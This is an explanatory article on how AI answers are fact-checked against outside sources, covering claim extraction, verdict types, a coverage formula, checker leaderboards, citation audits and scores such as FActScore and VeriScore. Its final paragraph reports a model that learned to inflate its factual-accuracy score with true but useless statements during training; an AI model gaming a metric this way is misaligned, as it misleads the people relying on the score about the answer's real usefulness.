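# Checking AI answers against outside sources, and where it fails

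## What it takes for an outside check to catch an error

Chatbots and AI search tools run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text word by word. Much of what they write about facts is right, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the rest. The common safeguard is an outside check, in which a person or another program compares the answer with something the model did not write, such as a document, a set of web pages or an expert's judgement. Other methods use no outside source. *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) reviews some that ask a model the same question several times and look for answers that disagree. These methods can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

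Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of its search results. When someone asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987. The museum, in Kingston, Jamaica, actually opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The AI startup Oumi tested the system for the Times on 4,326 searches in February 2026 and counted 91% of the answers as accurate, though Google objected that the test contained incorrect information. The Marley error is useful to follow because it is ordinary, and a reader who does not already know the date has no reason to doubt it.

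### From the claim to the correction

A checker must first identify a claim, which is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false. The bare reply "1987" is not quite a claim until it is combined with its question. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that replies "he was 25 years old". A reader can't check this without knowing that it refers to George Harrison's age when his first solo album was released. Hu and colleagues break each answer into triplets of a thing, a relation and another thing, so the 1987 answer would become (Marley's home, became a museum in, 1987). They split answers this finely because a long answer can contain nine true claims and one false one, and a comparison of the whole answer with a source can easily miss the false one.

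A check also needs a reference, which is whatever somebody checks the claim against, such as a document, a set of web pages, a record or an expert's judgement. The Overview linked to three pages. One was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs from a visit, with no opening date. Another was a travel blog that was inexact about the opening. The third, the Wikipedia article on the museum, gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who opened all three would still have been unsure when the museum opened. The National Library of Jamaica has a better reference, a scan of the Daily Gleaner's *Marley Museum Opens* (1986). It is a front-page photograph from 12 May 1986, and its caption describes Prime Minister Seaga "yesterday cutting the ribbon".

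The claim must then be compared with the source. This is sometimes easy, but having the right passage does not guarantee the right verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines a checker, a program (usually a language model, as here) that takes a claim and a reference and returns a verdict. One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly that. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the sentence refutes the claim, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule in the program changed it to "not enough information". The check therefore failed to reject a false claim even though the search had found the sentence that refutes it.

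An outside check can fail because the program doesn't find the evidence, or because it finds the evidence and doesn't use it correctly. In one part of their study, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the program collections of text so small that it was almost certain to find the right passage. With the standard search, it still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotated evidence was enough to settle, and in 33 of those cases the model had been given all the evidence. When the program had to search the full collections, which held some 20 million passages for the claims about Wikipedia topics, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The model was small, with 9 billion parameters, so these counts don't indicate how well the best checkers of late 2026 perform.

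The last step is to act on the verdict, which here means striking out the year or correcting it. An error that someone notices but leaves in the text has not been caught. *EduPanel* (2026) gives some reason to treat acting on an error as a separate step from noticing it. In the study, experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, among which the researchers had planted errors. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so they could tell the two apart to a degree. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21% of the time) as after a correct assessment (17%). Some of this is harmless, since an expert who spots a bad AI rating may rightly keep their own.

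### Supported is not the same as true

A comparison can end in one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if the reference states or implies it. It is *contradicted* if the reference states or implies that the claim is false. If neither holds, the verdict is *inconclusive*. Researchers also use other terms, such as "entailment" for supported, "refuted" for contradicted, and "neutral" or "not enough information" for inconclusive.

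A source that doesn't mention a claimed fact leaves the claim inconclusive rather than contradicted. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's own knowledge into an encyclopedia, illustrates this in its instructions for a checker, using a claim that a school was founded in 1920. A text that gives 1850 refutes the claim, but one that only places the school in Paris and mentions its art programmes leaves it open, because "absence of mention is not contradiction". Cedella Marley's photographs leave the Overview's 1987 open in the same way. A source can also leave a claim open by giving conflicting evidence. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had experts check deep research reports, which are long reports that an AI agent writes after searching and combining many sources. The paper calls a claim inconclusive when the evidence conflicts and nothing clearly resolves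 the conflict. The Wikipedia article with its two founding years fits that description.

Each of these verdicts describes how a claim relates to a source, not whether the claim is true. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators gave a claim the top score for support if it would have to be true assuming the source sentences were true. Rashkin and colleagues test for support by asking whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the claim, and they deliberately leave open whether P is right. So someone who read the Wikipedia article only as far as the place where it gave 1987 could correctly report that the passage supported the Overview, even though the claim was false. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the general point that a wrong answer can carry an accurate citation because the cited document is itself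 wrong. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for texts and giving them to a model to answer from.) A wrong source can also contradict a true claim, as the 1987 passage would have done if the Overview had given 1986.

The gap can be harder to see with scientific claims. Huang and colleagues point out that a paper cited in an AI report may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so it can support a claim that the field as a whole does not.

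### One document, many sources, or none

How reliable a verdict is depends a good deal on the sources available to check against. Sometimes one trusted document covers the claim, as the Gleaner's front page does for the opening of the museum, or a contract does for an AI summary of that contract. Being supported by the document is then nearly the same as being true, and the remaining errors are mostly mistakes in comparing the claim with the document.

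For many other claims, there are several sources, which cover the matter only partly or disagree. The opening of Marley's museum is an example. Even the newspaper that photographed it, the Jamaica Gleaner, later published a feature with conflicting dates (2015). The feature gives 11 May 1986 as the date the house opened to the public, but places the decision by Marley's widow Rita and others to turn it into a museum six years after his death in 1981, which would be 1987. A reader can't settle which date to believe by comparing the article with the claim, and needs a reason to trust one source over another. In this case, a newspaper printed the day after the ribbon-cutting is unlikely to have the year wrong.

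For some claims, there is no text to check against. Suppose the Overview had also advised a visitor with one free afternoon in Kingston to spend it at the museum. The visitor can look up the opening hours, but no source records whether the advice is good for this visitor. Similarly, no source records whether an untested scientific claim is true. The checker that Huang and colleagues built works from existing literature, and they list as a limitation that it cannot run an experiment when the literature has no answer. An expert may still have a view that can serve as a reference, but there is no record against which to check the expert.

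A long answer will often contain claims of all these kinds, so a given reference covers some of its errors and not others. *Coverage* is the share of an answer's errors that lie in claims the reference addresses. A source that confirms forty true statements but doesn't address the single false one has a coverage of zero for that answer. The usual way to check a deep research report is to compare each claim with the source it cites. Huang and colleagues note that this method skips claims without a citation, and that these are often the ones a model has put together from several documents.

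### How many errors get through

Write *a* for coverage, *b* for the chance that somebody makes the check, and *c* for the chance that a check of a covered claim catches the error. An outside check catches an error only if the reference covers it, somebody checks it and the check succeeds, so

share of errors that get through = 1 − (*a* × *b* × *c*).

Each step of the Marley check affects a term in the formula. A search that misses the right page lowers *a*, because the reference is then only what the search found. A claim that nobody picks out lowers *b*. Misreadings and verdicts that nobody acts on lower *c*. The formula leaves out true claims that a check wrongly rejects, though these waste time and can spoil a good answer.

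As an invented example, suppose there are 100 errors, with *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.67. The reference covers 70 of the errors, people check 35 of those, and the checks catch about 23. The other 77 get through, even though none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. If people check only one claim in ten (*b* = 0.1), they check 7 of the 70 covered errors and catch about 5.

At that point a better checker hardly helps. Raising *c* to 1, so that every check of a covered error succeeds, increases the number of errors caught from about 5 to 7 out of 100. Even if people also checked everything, 30 errors would remain because the reference doesn't cover them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation about the American food-assistance programme, has the same structure, except that AI looks for payment errors and people correct them. The simulation assumes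 that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. Perfect flagging would raise this to 80%, but it would not help with the types of error that the AI cannot detect.

For somebody using a chatbot or an AI search tool, *b* is largely up to them. The small print below each AI Overview reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* only asks them to "check important information", while its *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* recommends reading the linked sources to confirm that they support the answer. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* asks users to review the sources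 Claude cites and not to treat Claude as "a singular source of truth". This is sound advice, but users may not follow it. Users told to check important information must also decide what is important. Few would put the year a museum opened in that category unless they needed it for something like a plaque.

The formula also treats *a*, *b* and *c* as independent, but they are unlikely to be in practice. People may well check covered claims more often than uncovered ones, since they are more likely to think of looking up a date than a piece of advice. In the invented example above, if people still check half of all errors, but check 60% of the covered errors and about 27% of the rest, they catch 28 errors instead of 23. If they check only 40% of the covered errors and about 73% of the rest, they catch 19.

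*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, suggests that checking also depends on how good the AI is. It models a worker who receives AI drafts, each with at most one error that matters, and who keeps checking only as long as it is worth the time. If the AI's error rate is below a certain threshold, the worker doesn't check at all, and every error gets through. Above the threshold, errors end up in the finished work at exactly the threshold rate, whatever the AI's error rate.

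If the threshold is a hypothetical 2% of drafts and the AI makes an error in 10% of its drafts, 2% are still wrong after checking, so a fifth of the errors get through. With a better AI that errs in 4% of drafts, 2% are still wrong after checking, which is half of the errors. With an AI that errs in 1% of drafts, the worker doesn't check, so all the errors get through, but only 1% of drafts are wrong. As the AI improves, the share of errors that checking catches falls from 80% to zero, even though the finished work gets no worse. This assumes that the worker knows the AI's error rate. A worker who thought the first AI erred in only 1% of drafts would not check them, and 10% of the finished drafts would be wrong.

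## Checking an answer against one supplied document

An outside check is most likely to work when a single trusted document settles the whole answer, as when somebody asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The contract covers every claim, because a summary should contain only what the contract states or implies. A program can also check every claim. If it does, *a* and *b* in the formula above are close to 1, and the check's success depends almost entirely on *c*, the chance that a comparison catches an error. Even for the best checkers of late 2026, *c* is well below 1, and it varies widely with the kind of text.

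### From document to verdict

The checker takes in the document and one claim. Many checkers can handle only a limited length of text at a time, so the program first cuts the document into passages. For each passage, a model estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim. The program keeps the highest estimate, since one good passage is enough to support a claim, and compares it with a threshold. If the estimates for the passages are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the usual rule is

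claim supported if max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …) ≥ 0.5.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) applies this rule to five checkers. The rule gives two verdicts instead of three, because it labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". This loses little for a summary, because neither kind of claim belongs in one.

Some programs distinguish claims the document contradicts from claims it never mentions. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), a language model first breaks the answer into single claims. The program then cuts the document in five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives at most 31 passages. A smaller model estimates how likely each passage is to imply the claim and how likely it is to contradict it. The claim's score is the highest probability of support minus the highest probability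 of contradiction, so probabilities of 0.92 and 0.05 give a score of 0.87. A claim the document never mentions gets low values for both, so its score is near zero.

The program flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores and flags the answer if the mean is below a threshold. This makes it stricter about contradictions than about additions. Suppose nine claims score 0.9 and a tenth, which the document doesn't mention, scores 0.01. The geometric mean is about 0.57, so the answer passes if the threshold is 0.5.

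### Split evidence and borrowed wording

Splitting a document into passages can separate the pieces of evidence that together support a true claim. The Gleaner's front page shows that Marley's museum opened on 11 May 1986, but only if the reader combines the caption with the newspaper's date. According to the caption, the prime minister cut the ribbon "yesterday", and the date shows which day that was. If a program puts the caption in one passage and the date in another, neither passage implies the claim on its own, and the program rejects it.

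To measure this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a checker that can read long documents whole, on whole documents and then on the same documents cut into pieces of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With the pieces, it returned "supported" 6% less often on average. For claims whose wording matched the whole document better than it matched any one piece, cutting changed more than 10% of the verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

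The checkers also relied heavily on shared wording. Suppose a report says "The trial enrolled 240 patients at six hospitals in Norway", and an AI summary repeats the sentence but changes Norway to Sweden. Eight of the nine two-word sequences in the false claim also occur in the report. A true summary, "Two hundred and forty people took part, all at Norwegian hospitals", shares none. Godbole and Jia sorted the claims by this kind of overlap. Among summaries and long answers with the most overlap, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They were also more likely to reject true claims that used different wording from the source. Human readers can also easily miss a wrong name in an otherwise copied sentence.

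### How accurate the best checkers are

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes a public leaderboard that ranks checkers on eleven datasets. Each item has one or more documents, a claim, and a human label for whether the documents support the claim. The test set has 29,320 claims.

The leaderboard uses *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Ordinary accuracy can make a poor checker look good. If 90% of claims are supported, a program that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, no better than random guessing. The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each dataset and then averages the results with equal weight, so the smallest dataset, with 358 claims, counts as much as the largest, with 16,371.

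On 15 November 2026 the best published average was about 79.5%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for their own product, against 79.45% for the best system on the leaderboard. They copied the leaderboard's scores on 9 November and rechecked them on the 15th. GauntletScore puts questions to up to three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it. Its lead is too small to matter, because their margin of error is about one point in each direction. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

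The average hides large differences between datasets. The table gives the range for the six published systems with the highest averages, then the two component rates for one of the fast, cheap models inside GauntletScore.

| Dataset | What the claims come from | Balanced accuracy, top six systems | Supported claims accepted, fast model | Unsupported claims caught, fast model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
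| REVEAL | Steps in a model's written reasoning | 89–92% | 95% | 81% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries written from supplied texts | 87–91% | 93% | 79% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 83–89% | 95% | 75% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 72–75% | 98% | 47% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Whole summaries of news articles | 64–68% | 97% | 37% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 59–61% | 70% | 51% |

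The leaderboard's average isn't a reliable value of *c* for someone's own documents, because results vary with the material. The fast model catches four in five unsupported reasoning steps but little more than a third of the faulty news summaries.

For the news summaries, this is partly because the dataset treats a whole summary, about three sentences long, as one claim, and a typical faulty summary has only one wrong detail. The fast model caught 21 of the 57 faulty summaries. GauntletScore, which also checks each sentence separately, caught 33. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the errors that only their system found were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer the article never names. AI agents classified these errors, and no person checked their work. Hu and colleagues split answers into small parts to avoid this kind of miss.

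Document length explains much less. The fast model's balanced accuracy falls from 80% for documents under 200 words to 75% for those of 800 words or more, a small drop compared with the 30-point gap between REVEAL and ExpertQA. Long answers alone don't explain the gap either, since LFQA also consists of long answers and checkers do well on it.

### When the labels may be wrong

Some of the apparent errors on the hard datasets may be errors in the human labels. One reason to suspect this is that leaderboard scores have risen slowly while language models have become far better at almost everything else. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, once the leader, averaged 77.4% on the benchmark's validation claims in Godbole and Jia's study, and the best average on the test claims is now about two points higher. The general-purpose frontier model inside GauntletScore did no better than the specialised systems, scoring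 79.6% on a sample of the test claims.

Balanced accuracy is also very sensitive to mislabelled claims in the smaller class. ExpertQA has 2,971 claims labelled "supported" and 731 labelled "unsupported". Suppose, for illustration, that 330 of the 731 are in fact supported and all other labels are right. Only 9% of all labels would be wrong, but a perfect checker would flag just 401 of the 731 claims labelled "unsupported", or 55%, and its measured balanced accuracy would be 77%.

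These mistakes can't explain the whole shortfall on ExpertQA, because the fast model also rejects 30% of the claims that people marked as supported. Those rejections could be model errors, or the annotators may have been too lenient. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported ExpertQA claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B reached the same balanced accuracy with the two rates nearly swapped. This suggests that the two models have different thresholds for when a paraphrase becomes an unsupported addition, and human annotators may well differ in the same way.

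Annotators and checkers also may not have had the same evidence. Godbole and Jia point to earlier work that identified this as a major source of checkers' apparent errors. Their own analysis assumes the labels are accurate and leaves the effect of bad labels to future research. The leaderboard's scores therefore can't be used to separate checkers' errors from annotators' errors. A score of 60% on ExpertQA is no reason to trust a checker with expert answers, but the checker may be somewhat more accurate than its score suggests.

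### What the rates mean for 1,000 claims

The two fast models in Hobbs and Hinson's system each accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones, averaged over the eleven datasets. Suppose one of them checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported.

- Of the 100 unsupported claims, it catches 67 and lets 33 through.
- Of the 900 supported claims, it accepts 801 and wrongly flags 99.

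The checker accepts 834 claims, of which 33, about 4%, are unsupported. The check therefore cuts the share of unsupported claims from 10% to 4%, if somebody removes or corrects what it catches. That person has to review 166 flags, of which only 67, or 40%, point to a real error.

False alarms add up over a long answer. If the mistakes are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has a 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, chance of passing without a flag. More than two-thirds of such answers would go back to a human with at least one false flag.

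The frontier model, used alone, was stricter. It accepted about 80% of supported claims and caught about 80% of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would catch 80 of the 100 errors but wrongly flag 180 good claims. Its balanced accuracy is only about two points higher than the fast models', but it gives people more flags to review. A company checking drug labels might accept the extra flags, while someone tidying up meeting notes would probably turn the checker off.

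Cost also matters, since a long answer needs many checks. LLM-AggreFact notes that using GPT-4 as the checker could easily cost more than ten times as much as producing the answer. Letting cheap models settle the easy cases can save money. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, both fast models classified the claim as supported by the document with high confidence in 5,911 cases, a fifth of the total, and were right in 98.7% of them. The frontier model still had to check nearly all the rest.

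### How often AI summaries add something

The 10% error rate in the example is plausible. Vectara, a company that sells checking software, runs a leaderboard of how faithfully models summarise a supplied text. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and instructs it to use only the information in the passage and not to infer anything. Vectara's own checker then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. The "hallucination rate" is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

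Hobbs and Hinson report that, in the table of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had problems in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. Newer models were not reliably better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, against 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four of the newest models, at 5.6%. Because these rates count whole summaries, the share of individual claims that are unsupported is probably much lower.

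A program produced these rates, so its errors affect them. Godbole and Jia used checkers to estimate how many errors remained in a set of interview summaries. One checker's estimate was about 12 points too low and another's was about 11 points too high, although the two had the same balanced accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper about Vectara's own work, Tamber, Bao and colleagues cite the limitations of existing detectors as a reason for developing a second method.

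It is hard to judge whether the rates in Vectara's table are too high or too low. When the current version of the leaderboard launched, the checker flagged only 3.3% of one model's summaries. It therefore can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3% of that model's good summaries, but the figure doesn't show how many bad ones it missed. A model that rephrases more freely may also be wrongly flagged more often, if Vectara's checker shares the bias against paraphrase that Godbole and Jia found in others. So the newer models may add more unsupported content, or they may just follow the source's wording less closely. Only human readers could settle which, and the table doesn't include their verdicts.

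### Whether checkers use the evidence

A checker may also reach the right verdict without using the document. Language models retain many facts from training, so a model that has learned when Marley's museum opened could accept the date even if the document doesn't mention it. The check would then no longer rely on an outside source, and if the models that wrote and checked the answer had both learned the same false fact, the checker would miss the error.

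In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model relies on the evidence it is given. They gave the model a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

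On claims about Wikipedia topics, Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. GPT-4o-mini kept 45% and then 22%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and then less than 2%. All three are small or older models. The results after one deletion are weak evidence of memorization, because the remaining sentences may also support the claim. The accuracy left after four deletions is harder to explain this way. On scientific claims, GPT-4o-mini kept about 1% of its accuracy after four deletions, as expected if it had memorized more about Wikipedia topics than about the details of research papers.

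Deng and colleagues trained Llama in the ordinary way, on claims together with the evidence that settles them. It reached 96% accuracy on the Wikipedia claims, but it kept 89% of that accuracy after four rounds of deleting evidence. They trained another copy that also saw each claim with its evidence removed and had to answer "not enough information" in those cases. This copy also reached 96% at first, but kept only about 1% of that accuracy after the first deletion. The two models would look the same on an ordinary test, though only the second reliably stops giving a verdict when the evidence is removed.

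Memory may not be the full explanation. The ordinary training contained no examples for which the right answer was "not enough information", so the model may have learned always to pick a side. The stricter version was also less accurate on claims about climate change, a subject neither version had trained on, scoring 75% against the ordinary version's 84%. Some of that gap may come from claims the ordinary version got right from memory, which count as correct even though the model didn't check them against the document.

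A model checking an answer against a document can easily rely on a remembered fact that the document doesn't state. This risk is greatest for well-known subjects and smaller for a private contract, which the model has probably never seen.

### Looking up whether a source exists

The simplest outside check is to look up whether a cited paper or court case exists. The checker only has to compare the citation with a catalogue record, not judge what a passage implies. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

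HALLMARK tests programs that look for bad citations, using 2,526 entries. Of these, 1,036 are correct, and the rest contain errors of 14 types, from invented papers to real papers with the wrong authors. The most basic program only checks whether a citation's DOI, a permanent identifier for papers, leads anywhere. It caught 22% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct ones. It misses so many because many citations have no DOI, and because a bad citation can have another paper's DOI.

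Language models that checked citations from memory, with no access to a catalogue, did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 91% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 15 to 16% of the real ones. Memory works less well for papers that appeared after a model's training. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers in the main test, most of them from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. The two Claude models didn't get worse on the recent papers, though Kim and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen those records in training.

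Giving the models access to databases made false alarms more common in the simplest set-up. With up to five lookups per citation, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the bad citations but wrongly flagged 48% of the real ones. Sonnet with a lookup tool caught 99% and wrongly flagged 43%. The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. The LLMpedia instructions warn against this mistake of treating an absence as a contradiction.

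Kim and colleagues got far better results by first running their own rule-based program and passing only the uncertain cases to Sonnet. The combination caught 99% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones. They developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

False alarms matter more here than in the earlier example because bad citations are rarer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are bad, a rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. Sonnet alone would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 158 of the 980 real ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right. The two-step procedure would catch all 20 and wrongly flag about 36. Most of its flags would still be false accusations against an author, so Kim and colleagues want a person to review each one.

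People also disagree about what counts as a bad citation. A real paper cited with the wrong conference name is an error but not obviously a fabrication, and how such cases are counted changes which program ranks first. All these programs check only the bibliographic details, so they accept an accurate reference to a real paper even if the paper doesn't contain the claim it's cited for.

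## Splitting a long answer into claims and searching the web for each

Most chatbot answers don't come with one document that covers everything in them, so a program that checks one has to find its own reference. Since 2023 these programs have mostly followed the same five steps. They extract the claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own, search for texts about it, judge whether those texts support it, and add up the verdicts. The judging is much the same as with a supplied document, but the earlier steps add new ways to fail, and a poor search can leave coverage well below 1.

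### One biography through the five steps

Suppose a chatbot writes this about Ingrid Falk, an invented chemist:

> Ingrid Falk was a Norwegian chemist, born in Bergen in 1921. In 1962 she became the first woman to hold a chemistry chair in Norway outside Oslo. She died in 1988. She enjoyed repairing her neighbours' clocks.

Everything in it is true except the year of her death, which was 1994.

The program extracts six claims: her profession, her birthplace, her year of birth, the chair, her death and the clocks. It shortens one to "In 1962 she became the first woman to hold a chemistry chair in Norway", dropping "outside Oslo". The shortened claim is false, because a woman in Oslo already held a chemistry chair, so the program will reject something the chatbot never wrote. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a program that tries to avoid this by telling the model to keep every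 detail of time and place that a claim needs. *FactReasoner* (2025) instructs the model to keep the original wording where possible.

The program should replace the pronoun in a claim such as "She died in 1988" with a name. Song and colleagues found that an early program skipped this step and produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." The program in this example does make the replacement and writes "Ingrid Falk died in 1988", but that could still refer to anyone called Ingrid Falk.

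The top search result for that sentence is a page about a skier called Ingrid Falk, who did die in 1988. The search for the claim about the clocks returns several pages about the chemist, but none mentions her hobbies.

In the judging step, the model compares the claim about her death with the skier's page and accepts it. It rejects the shortened claim about the chair. It finds nothing about the clocks and calls that claim unsupported, because it has only two verdicts to choose from.

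The program accepts four of the six claims, so it gives the biography a score of 67%, although five of the six are true (83%). The score is only somewhat too low, but half the verdicts are wrong. Anyone who used them to correct the biography would remove two true statements and keep the only false one.

### How errors build up from step to step

For a claim to get a sound verdict, every step has to work. Suppose extraction and rewriting leave 95% of claims intact, the search finds the right passage for 90% of those, and the model judges 85% of the claims correctly when it has the right passage. The share of claims that pass through without an error is then

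0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73.

More than a quarter of the claims go wrong somewhere, though no step fails more than 15% of the time. Even a perfect judge would only raise the share of claims that get through every step correctly to about 86%. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the steps fail independently, and claims about an obscure person, for example, are probably hard at every step. It also doesn't account for claims that go wrong at some step but still get the right verdict by luck.

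Poor searching causes a good part of the accuracy loss in real systems. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) collect earlier results in which AI fact-checkers were 54% to 73% accurate with evidence they had found themselves, but over 81% accurate with evidence chosen by human annotators. To narrow the gap, they turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers into instructions for models to consult as they work. This raised the accuracy of the four models they tried by 2 to 5 points on 491 real-world claims, mostly by improving the searches, and the best model reached 77%.

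### From FActScore to F1@K

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the five-step method in *FActScore*. A FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. This is a problem because users are least likely to notice mistakes about people they have never heard of.

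Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. The best variant for each system gave an average score within two points of the human one. An average can be this accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the wrongly accepted claims roughly balance the wrongly rejected ones.

A score of this kind also rewards saying very little. If the chatbot had written only "Ingrid Falk was a Norwegian chemist", it would have scored 100%. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a measure of how much the answer tells the reader. If an answer has *S* supported and *U* unsupported claims, and a good answer should contain *K* supported ones, then

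precision = *S* / (*S* + *U*)

recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 40/50 = 0.80. With *K* = 64, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625 and its F1@K is about 0.70. A cautious answer with 10 supported claims and no others has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.16, and its F1@K is 0.27.

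*K* is the weak point, because no one knows how many facts a good answer should contain. With *K* = 40, the answer above would score 0.89 instead of 0.70. Song and colleagues' program, VeriScore, sets *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so a model's score depends on which other models took part. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes replacing *K* with a set of facts collected from documents about the question, and measuring how many of them the answer includes.

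Wei and colleagues also compared SAFE's labels with those that Min and colleagues had paid human annotators to produce. The two agreed on 72% of the claims. Wei's team then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 of them. SAFE did better than the annotators at a small fraction of the cost, but it still made mistakes. If those 100 cases are typical, SAFE was wrong in 24% of the disagreements, or about 7% of all claims, not counting claims that both SAFE and the annotators got wrong. The annotators had also worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so some of their apparent mistakes may have been accurate reports that Wikipedia didn't support the claim.

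The comparison used only biographies, and SAFE's way of splitting text worked less well on other kinds of writing. Song and colleagues found that it extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". It also split a remark about Napoleon's last home into four overlapping claims, the simplest being "Longwood House is a place", and gave each the same weight in the score. Their own method, VeriScore, skips opinions, advice and fiction, and uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns as it extracts claims. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

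### How far the newer scores can be trusted

VeriScore has become a common measure. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure and runs it with GPT-5. Other projects try to make the method cheaper, since a long answer can need dozens of searches. *VeriFastScore* (2025) merges several of VeriScore's steps. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, searches only when the model isn't confident enough to judge directly, and keeps the evidence for later claims. The claims it judges without searching get no outside check.

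The most thorough recent test of such scores is by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with five published methods that are supposed to make models more factual, and scored the results with VeriScore. Almost none of the methods beat the untrained model by a significant margin. Choices about the scoring mattered more:

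- When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the methods changed places in the ranking.
- The untrained model's biographies had an F1@K of 0.44 with *K* = 5 and 0.33 with *K* = 29, although the texts were identical.
- When they scored the same answers twice, VeriScore extracted the same list of claims less than half the time.
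- When they discarded claims that had nothing to do with the question, precision fell by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for other requests.

A model can learn to raise its factual accuracy score with true but useless statements. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual accuracy during training.

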